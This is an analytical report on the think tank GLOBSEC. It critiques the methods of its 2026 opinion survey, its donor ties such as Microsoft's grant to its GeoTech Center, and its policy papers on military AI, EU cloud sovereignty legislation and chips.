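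Timing can distort a comparison even when the method stays the same. HarrisX interviewed Hungarians soon after the election that ended Viktor Orbán's 16 years in power, and found that 71% trusted their government and 55% called their democracy strong. Klingová wondered whether the enthusiasm would last.

GLOBSEC thanks HarrisX in the report for support that "ensured continuity of the Trends", which is odd because HarrisX's involvement is probably one reason why the new figures are hard to compare with the old ones. GLOBSEC does not explain the phrase, but it probably means that HarrisX's support allowed the survey to take place at all. A pollster's "support" often means free or discounted interviews, and GLOBSEC depends on project grants that can end. HarrisX got publicity in return. The cover carries the line "Powered by HarrisX data", and the company calls the study "GLOBSEC-HarrisX Trends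 2026" on its own website.

### Does agreement show that propaganda worked?

GLOBSEC introduces its findings on the war by saying that "propaganda has taken root", and adds that support for military aid to Ukraine is weakest where "Kremlin-originated narratives" are most widespread. The survey results show this pattern, with support for NATO's military aid to Ukraine lowest in Bulgaria (36%) and Hungary (33%). However, the survey does not measure where people got their beliefs.

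GLOBSEC offers another explanation for Bulgaria in the same report. Many Bulgarians remember Russia as the power that intervened against Ottoman rule, and pro-Russian parties have won elections or blocked reformist coalitions. Russian messages may work better on such an audience, but people could also have reached the same view without them. People who already dislike paying for the war could even adopt the messages to justify their dislike.

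Mahdalová finds a similar pattern in other data. People have the best opinion of Russia in the countries that score worst on the Media Literacy Index, which ranks societies by how well they can resist disinformation. This fits GLOBSEC's account and makes the pattern less likely to be an accident of one survey. But the evidence has the same weakness, because countries with low scores also differ from the rest in wealth, history and trust in institutions, and comparing a few countries can't separate these causes. To show that disinformation changed minds, researchers would have to track what the same people saw and believed over time, or show a claim to a randomly chosen group and compare it with a group that didn't see it.

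Wording is a further problem, because many people tend to agree with whatever statement is put to them. The Slovak results may reflect this. Almost two thirds hold Russia mainly responsible for the war and over half say that oppression justified the invasion, so about 15% or more must have said both. In Bulgaria, 51% hold Russia responsible and 65% accept the oppression claim, so the overlap is at least 16%. The two answers can be consistent, since a person can think that Russia started the war and had a good reason to. But some respondents probably agreed out of habit or politeness, and asking people to choose between two opposing views would reduce that effect.

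GLOBSEC does sometimes vary the wording of a question on purpose and publish both results. In the European NATO countries surveyed, 61% support higher defence spending, but only 44% do if it means cuts to healthcare or social security. In Bulgaria, support falls from 65% to 34%. Similarly, 62% agree that Europe should stop buying Russian energy because of the risk of political pressure, but 49% would let their own country buy it if costs ran high, so at least 11% took both positions. Such pairs are more informative than either number alone because they show how firm an opinion is. It would be useful to vary the wording of the claims about the war too.

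Another problem is that opinions can be labelled propaganda. The statement that the oppression of Russian speakers justified an invasion combines a factual allegation with a moral judgement in favour of the war. The statement that the West provoked the war is a claim about causes, and some Western scholars defend it. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer has argued since 2014 that NATO's expansion was the main cause of the conflict in Ukraine. He may well be wrong, but people can hold that view without having got it from Russian propaganda.

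GLOBSEC could reply that a claim is useful to the Kremlin no matter who sincerely believes it, and that governments need to know how common the belief is. That is a fair reason to ask the question, but it doesn't justify treating every "yes" as a success for Russian propaganda. The EU's concept of foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) is helpful here because it covers only the conduct of foreign actors, such as running coordinated fake accounts, which an opinion poll can't detect.

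The survey report also has a political purpose. GLOBSEC's *Report March 2025* (2025), a filing to the EU, gives the organisation's main goal as "to shape policy and global debate". The survey report's first recommendation to governments concerns public doubts about the economic benefits of defence investment. GLOBSEC advises governments to present the spending as a source of jobs and growth as well as a response to threats. This is advice on how to persuade the public, and GLOBSEC's donors include several arms makers. That doesn't make the interviews less valid, but readers should consider the survey results separately from the recommendations.

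### The EU code on disinformation

GLOBSEC made that filing as a signatory of the EU's code on disinformation. Online platforms, advertising companies, fact-checkers and research groups join the code voluntarily, choose the commitments that apply to them and report on what they have done. Since July 2025 the code has been part of the framework of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Regulators can use the code to judge whether the largest platforms are controlling the risks they create.

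The website disinfocode.eu lists five reports by GLOBSEC, dated January 2023, March 2024, March 2025, September 2025 and March 2026. The first two have a submission date of 14 March 2025, probably because someone transferred older files to the site that day. The reports describe GLOBSEC and its work, including its forum, the Tatra Summit and its closed-door policy dialogues. A think tank has much less to report than a platform because it doesn't sell advertising space or remove fake accounts. Since GLOBSEC is reporting on itself, the reports are poor evidence that its work has reduced disinformation.

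Access is probably the more valuable part of membership. Signatories meet the European Commission and the platforms in a permanent task force, where a Central European organisation can raise problems that a company's headquarters might overlook. But Google and Microsoft are also signatories, and both gave GLOBSEC money in 2023. This creates a conflict of interest, even if the donor list is public, because GLOBSEC helps to hold platforms to their promises. GLOBSEC also addresses disinformation at its forum, where a 2026 session on art and culture treated propaganda and information manipulation as weapons aimed at people's minds.

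### Who uses the figures

The survey's clearest use is in the press, where journalists look for the findings about their own country. On the day of publication, the Slovak news agency TASR led with conscription, in Teraz.sk's *Prieskum GLOBSEC:Koľko Slovákov chce povinnú vojenčinu a brániť vlasť?* (2026), and ta3 led with the contrast between Slovaks' wish for a European army and their reluctance to fight. The Czech news agency ČTK, whose report Augustová published, led with the economic harm that Czechs expect from EU policies. Novinky's *NATO je záruka bezpečnosti a z EU pryč nikdo nechce* (2026) ("NATO is a guarantee of security and nobody wants to leave the EU") has a more reassuring headline, but it overstates the finding that leaving has no majority in any member state. Three weeks later, the Czech weekly *Ekonom* published a data feature based on the survey.

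Mediapool's *Над половината българи оправдават руската инвазия в Украйна* (2026) reports that 51% of Bulgarians call Russia their country's most important strategic partner. But about a quarter of Bulgarians also named China, so respondents could evidently name several partners, and the 51% put Russia among the most important.

This coverage shows that GLOBSEC can get its numbers into the news in several countries within a day, but not that a government changed a policy because of them. The figures also last, and in September 2026 the 2023 chart on blame for the war was circulating on social media again. Mahdalová pointed out that the numbers were three years old, but the headline above her article still gave the Slovak 40% in the present tense. GLOBSEC's newer figure of almost two thirds dated from May but came out seven weeks after her article.

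## Policy papers on artificial intelligence and technology

GLOBSEC's papers on artificial intelligence are mainly for officials, officers and companies, a smaller audience than that of its surveys. Most of them deal with how Europe can gain more control over its technology without weakening its ties with the United States.

### Early proposals

GLOBSEC's first project in this field, the Artificial Intelligence for Security Initiative, examined what new technology meant for transatlantic defence. Its opening paper, *The Case for a Transatlantic AI Centre of Excellence*, proposed a new institution. In NATO, a centre of excellence is a specialist institute, funded by one or more countries, that trains officers, tests ideas and helps write doctrine. GLOBSEC wanted this one to build the allies' expertise so that they could use AI, control it and limit its harms, and thought that success might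 decide whether they kept their geopolitical lead.

GLOBSEC's web page for the paper lists no author, date or funder. GLOBSEC does state there that it was "fully independent in implementing the project", which suggests an outside sponsor. The paper probably predates NATO's first AI strategy, of October 2021, because GLOBSEC wrote as if work on the subject had yet to begin.

NATO later took on parts of the task but divided them between several bodies. According to NATO, its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board turns the alliance's principles for responsible use of AI into practical standards that all members can apply. DIANA, an accelerator for defence start-ups, began in 2022 and now works through 16 local accelerators, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration* (2026). Neither is a centre of excellence for AI, and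 there is no evidence that GLOBSEC's paper led to either. Many people inside and outside NATO were making similar suggestions at the time.

A later project, GLOBSEC's *Future Democracy Technology Initiative*, addressed AI's effect on politics. Its stated aims were to help democracies benefit from AI, protect them from foreign adversaries who use it, and stop people from spreading harmful content with it. GLOBSEC also wanted to build public trust in AI tools and teach people to use them. These aims are so broad that it would be hard to say whether the project met them.

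### The GeoTech Center

The GLOBSEC GeoTech Center, which now produces most of the organisation's work on technology, dates from 2024. John Allen joined the board of the GLOBSEC US Foundation that July to set up the Center. At the forum in Prague a few weeks later, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised the Center $3 million over three years. GLOBSEC announced the pledge in September.

Spread evenly, the gift comes to $1 million a year, two and a half times the foundation's revenue in 2023. That would be about 11% of the whole group's income, which is within GLOBSEC's 15% cap, but the gift would almost certainly exceed the cap if GLOBSEC measures it against the foundation's income alone.

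Allen himself has worked as a strategic adviser to Microsoft, according to the biography GLOBSEC published when he joined the board. GLOBSEC said in 2024 that it would look for a wider range of partners in the United States and Europe. Until it names some, it is reasonable to assume that the Center depends heavily on Microsoft, which has a direct interest in European rules on cloud computing and AI.

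The Center is part of the Washington foundation, which runs it "intellectually and administratively", but it relies on contributors in Brussels, Prague, Warsaw, Berlin and elsewhere. Alena Kudzko, now a senior fellow, was once both executive director of the foundation and a vice president of GLOBSEC.

The Center has a small staff. GLOBSEC's *Our team* page lists Allen, two people in support roles, senior research fellow Luís Viegas, and three outside senior fellows, including Kudzko. In January 2026 the Center advertised for an assistant director to lead its research, a post Alexandr Burilkov had held, and the page currently lists nobody with that title. A team this small can comment quickly on new laws and commission papers from outsiders, but it can hardly run long research projects of its own.

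The Center's advisers include Kersti Kaljulaid, the former Estonian president; Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*; General Philippe Lavigne, who ran NATO's command for military transformation until 2024 (GLOBSEC, 2024); and Eva Maydell, a member of the European Parliament. The Parliament is considering several of the laws that the Center writes about.

GLOBSEC asks the Center to help Europe develop and adopt important technologies faster and to bring European and American technology policy closer together. These goals can conflict, since the fastest way to adopt a technology is often to buy it from an American company. In its 2026 papers, the Center largely tries to reconcile them.

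### NATO, the EU and military AI

The Center published GLOBSEC's *AI and Allied Defence* on 25 June 2026. The paper starts from the premise that AI is moving from experiments into the core of military work, including planning, intelligence, logistics, command and autonomous systems, and that the war in Ukraine is speeding this up. NATO and the EU are both writing rules for military AI, but NATO stresses interoperability, while the EU stresses technological sovereignty and a stronger industry of its own.

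GLOBSEC argues that "unmanaged decoupling" is a greater danger than these different aims. In this scenario, each organisation builds its own data systems, tests and rules without checking that they fit together, and the allies discover the gaps during a crisis. GLOBSEC thinks decisions made in the next two to three years will determine whether this happens. Such a deadline is plausible because armies keep equipment for decades, but the exact number of years is a guess.

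Armies can differ in where they store data, who may see it and what format it is in. Testing can also differ, because the EU's AI Act doesn't cover systems built only for military purposes. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* explains that these systems skip the Act's conformity assessment, which checks risk management, data governance and cybersecurity. Aljosa Ajanovic, of the digital rights group EDRi, argued there that checking a military system when it enters civilian use is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how its makers collected data and trained the model. Another interviewee replied that military buyers already impose their own demanding standards. If both are right, there are two sets of tests. Governance can differ in who answers for a system's mistakes and what records its users must keep.

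For example, a European company might write software that finds vehicles and people in satellite images. Such a product is realistic, since the law firm CMS describes a European project, IntSen2, that applies AI to satellite intelligence. An EU country's army might buy the software for use with NATO, and its border police might buy a civilian version.

The army runs the software in a cloud. A law proposed by the European Commission would require the most sensitive defence work to use a cloud free of interference from any non-EU country. But American, British and Turkish officers in the same NATO headquarters need to know within minutes where the vehicles are. The company can solve this by keeping the images and the software in a European cloud and sending out only the results, in a format every ally's system can read. It is harder to let American specialists examine the original images when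 they think the software has made a mistake.

The civilian version would probably need an assessment under the AI Act, which classifies much of the AI used to identify people at borders as high-risk. The military version would not need one, but NATO's forces would want to see it work with their own systems in an exercise. Neither test can replace the other, because even software with excellent documentation can send coordinates that an ally's computer misreads. Developers also retrain AI systems often. If each approval took three months and they ran one after the other, an improvement to both versions would take six months to clear. If the two authorities accepted some of the same evidence and worked in parallel, it could take about three.

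The company can therefore satisfy both organisations with some extra engineering, if someone has agreed on the format, the records and the shared test evidence beforehand. This supports GLOBSEC's argument that the lack of coordination does more harm than the difference in aims.

*NATO's digital arsenal*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank, discusses new American drone software called the Government Reference Architecture. The United States would like allies to adopt American standards and software. Some allies fear that this would be expensive and reduce their freedom of action and sovereignty. If the common standard is an American product, a country can't fully adopt it and also control all of its own software. Governments would still have to choose between the two even with better coordination, though coordination would make the choice clearer.

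### Would GLOBSEC's remedy work?

GLOBSEC recommends closer coordination, responsible adoption of AI and a more coherent defence industry across the Atlantic. Its most specific proposal is for NATO and the EU to share a baseline called "responsibility by design" while keeping their separate mandates. This means developers and armies should decide who is responsible for a system, and how people will supervise it, during development rather than after something goes wrong.

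The Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) had already made responsibility by design the theme of its main report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), nine months earlier. *Pathways to Action* (2026), from the international REAIM summits on responsible military AI, also takes note of the idea. GLOBSEC's contribution was to suggest it as a bridge between NATO and the EU.

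A shared NATO-EU baseline for responsible AI is sensible and could spare companies a second set of paperwork, but it addresses the area where the two organisations differ least. NATO's principles already cover lawfulness, accountability, traceability, reliability, human control and the reduction of bias. An EU white paper on defence AI refers to those same principles, according to the German Marshall Fund's *From Divergence to Cooperation*. The two organisations disagree much less about what responsible AI is than about whose cloud, chips and software their members should buy. GLOBSEC itself lists dependence on American cloud services, computing power and software as a major concern, and a shared baseline would not settle whether armies should buy American technology.

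NATO and the EU also have trouble coordinating. Spatafora (2026), in *The Union, the Star and the Eagle*, found that most of their cooperation takes place between staff, and that their different memberships and fear of duplicating each other's work limit what they attempt. Turkey belongs only to NATO and Cyprus only to the EU, and their dispute has obstructed the exchange of classified information for years. Data-sharing on military AI would face the same problem. The official progress report by NATO (2026) and the EU is more positive, recording "substantial and sustained progress" in the year to May 2026, including on new technologies, though the two organisations were reporting on their own work.

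There is also evidence that decoupling has not gone far. The German Marshall Fund describes growing investment, contracts and joint production between European and American defence companies. In the first round of a drone competition, the Pentagon selected 11 companies for orders, including two European companies and one transatlantic company. Companies that want to sell on both sides of the Atlantic have a strong reason to make their products compatible, whatever NATO and the EU do. That reason weakens if each side starts to reserve its market for its own suppliers, and the EU's proposed law on cloud computing would be a step in that direction.

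### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026 to address Europe's shortage of data centres and its dependence on foreign companies for cloud and AI services. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had recommended such a law in his 2024 report on the EU's competitiveness, according to *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS).

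The GeoTech Center published its analysis a week after the proposal. GLOBSEC called the package containing the bill a "decisive break" with Europe's habit of regulating technology, because the EU would now also use public money and contracts to build an industry. The bill centres on ranking cloud services in four tiers. The table follows GLOBSEC's reading.

| Tier | Main requirement | What it means for American providers |
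|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider stores and processes data inside the EU | Open to them |
| 2 | The provider also shows independence from non-EU influence and discloses its software suppliers | Possibly open |
| 3 | Owners inside the EU control the provider | Closed, unless the Commission recognises a provider's country |
| 4 | Full control of the software supply chain, with no foreign interference | In practice closed |

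Public authorities would have to assess the risks of depending on a provider before buying from it. In sensitive sectors, some contracts would go only to providers at tier 2 or above. GLOBSEC concludes that the Commission is not trying to shut American companies out. These companies would keep most of their commercial customers and a large share of their public ones, and would lose access mainly to strategic government work, defence and critical infrastructure.

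GLOBSEC describes tier 2 more strictly than the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty* requires audits and measures to reduce foreign control at the second level, while GLOBSEC requires "demonstrated independence" from foreign influence. An American company could probably meet RUSI's test by encrypting data and giving the keys to a European partner. It would struggle to meet GLOBSEC's, because American law can oblige it to hand over data that it stores abroad. GLOBSEC's "potentially" leaves open whether American companies could qualify, which would determine how much business Microsoft and its rivals stand to lose.

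RUSI also notes that national governments would decide how sensitive their own work is. A government content with its American provider could classify most of its work as low-risk and carry on as before. Another could classify most of its work as high-risk, and companies would then face different national decisions under one European law.

Outside experts disagree about what the bill would achieve. The Cross-Border Data Forum, introducing a legal analysis by Propp (2026), *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act*, describes the bill as largely an attempt to "dethrone" American companies in the European market. Irion and Zuzanna Warso (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expect it to preserve the status quo. They object that the bill presents dependence as a sovereignty problem but treats it as an information security problem, which does little to help European and open-source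 alternatives grow.

GLOBSEC's reading falls between these two and seems the most careful about who could sell what. It also suits Microsoft, and the analysis does not mention the company's grant to the Center. But Irion and Warso, who want Europe to rely less on such companies, also expect them to keep most of their position, so the grant is less likely to explain GLOBSEC's conclusion. The phrase "decisive break" is the weaker part of the analysis, since it is hard to reconcile with a market that would stay mostly open to the same companies.

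The other half of the bill is meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, according to Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026). That would require growth of about 25% a year over five years (3^(1/5) ≈ 1.25) or about 17% a year over seven. The Commission could name strategic projects, which would get priority for funding and simpler procedures. Data centres in special "acceleration zones" would get permits faster.

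GLOBSEC sees slow construction as one of Europe's old bottlenecks and welcomes faster permits. These would help speed up building, but they don't supply electricity or chips. They also don't make Europe more sovereign by themselves, since an American company can own a data centre in Frankfurt as easily as a European one can. GLOBSEC expects the bill to steer investment towards "EU-aligned infrastructure", but this will happen only if the rules on public contracts create enough demand for European providers.

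The bill is still far from becoming law, since Parliament and the governments of the member states must both agree to it. On 11 November 2026, members of the Parliament presented a report on it and said it should give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its own companies compete, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). A week later, the Parliament's research service still listed it as legislation in progress. Several European organisations supported it, while critics, mostly from outside the EU, called it discriminatory. The tiers GLOBSEC described in June may therefore change.

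### Subjects the papers cover and leave out

The Center's papers on computer chips follow the same line as its work on the cloud. *The Fab is Not Enough*, from April 2026, notes that Europe uses about 20% of the world's chips and remains exposed to pressure from those who make them. As the title suggests, GLOBSEC doesn't think building factories will solve this, and a second paper that month cited the collapse of Intel's plan for a giant plant in Magdeburg, in eastern Germany. In June the Center described the EU's new chips bill as an attempt to capture more valuable parts of the industry while moving closer to "trusted partners". GLOBSEC seems to want Europe and its allies to depend on each other, rather than Europe making everything itself. Its two cyber papers of 2026 similarly cover how Europe can deter attacks as well as recover from them.

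GLOBSEC's *Publications* and *Insights and Publications* list 11 papers from February to September 2026. Three are about chips, two about cyber policy and two about defence technology. The others deal with cloud computing, open-source software, critical infrastructure and the uneven use of AI by European companies. One of the defence papers, Noah Sylvia's *Public-Private Relationships in European Defence Tech* (2026), introduces the subject to non-specialist policymakers. Sylvia asks who really controls military capabilities when armies depend on commercial companies to provide them.

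No title in either list concerns the safety of the most capable AI models. Researchers in that field study whether developers can keep such models under human control, how to test them for dangerous abilities before release, and what governments should do if a test goes badly. The Center writes about AI mainly as something that Europe needs to own, buy or use sooner. This is a reasonable speciality for a security think tank with few staff, and *AI and Allied Defence* does deal with responsibility for military systems. But the omission matters for the Center's own argument, because governments that put these models into command systems and critical infrastructure need to know how reliably the models follow instructions as well as which country they come from. None of the titles is about civil liberties or jobs either, although most respondents to GLOBSEC's survey expected AI to destroy more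 jobs than it creates.

### Have the papers influenced anyone?

So far, no law or NATO decision is known to have come from a proposal in GLOBSEC's AI papers, and searches for their titles turn up no citations by outside organisations. Such searches would miss private briefings and many replies to official consultations, and the 2026 papers have been out for only a few months. The proposal for a centre of excellence is much older, but no such centre is known to have been set up.

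The Center analysed the cloud bill after the Commission had published it, so the analysis could affect only the amendments. The Center was also not the first to propose "responsibility by design".

The Center has ways to reach decision-makers. Maydell can propose amendments in the Parliament, Lavigne has inside knowledge of NATO's command, and the Prague GeoTech Summit brings ministers and technology executives together every year. If the papers have influence, it probably comes through such contacts. GLOBSEC could demonstrate that influence by publishing its submissions to consultations or pointing to an amendment that uses its wording.
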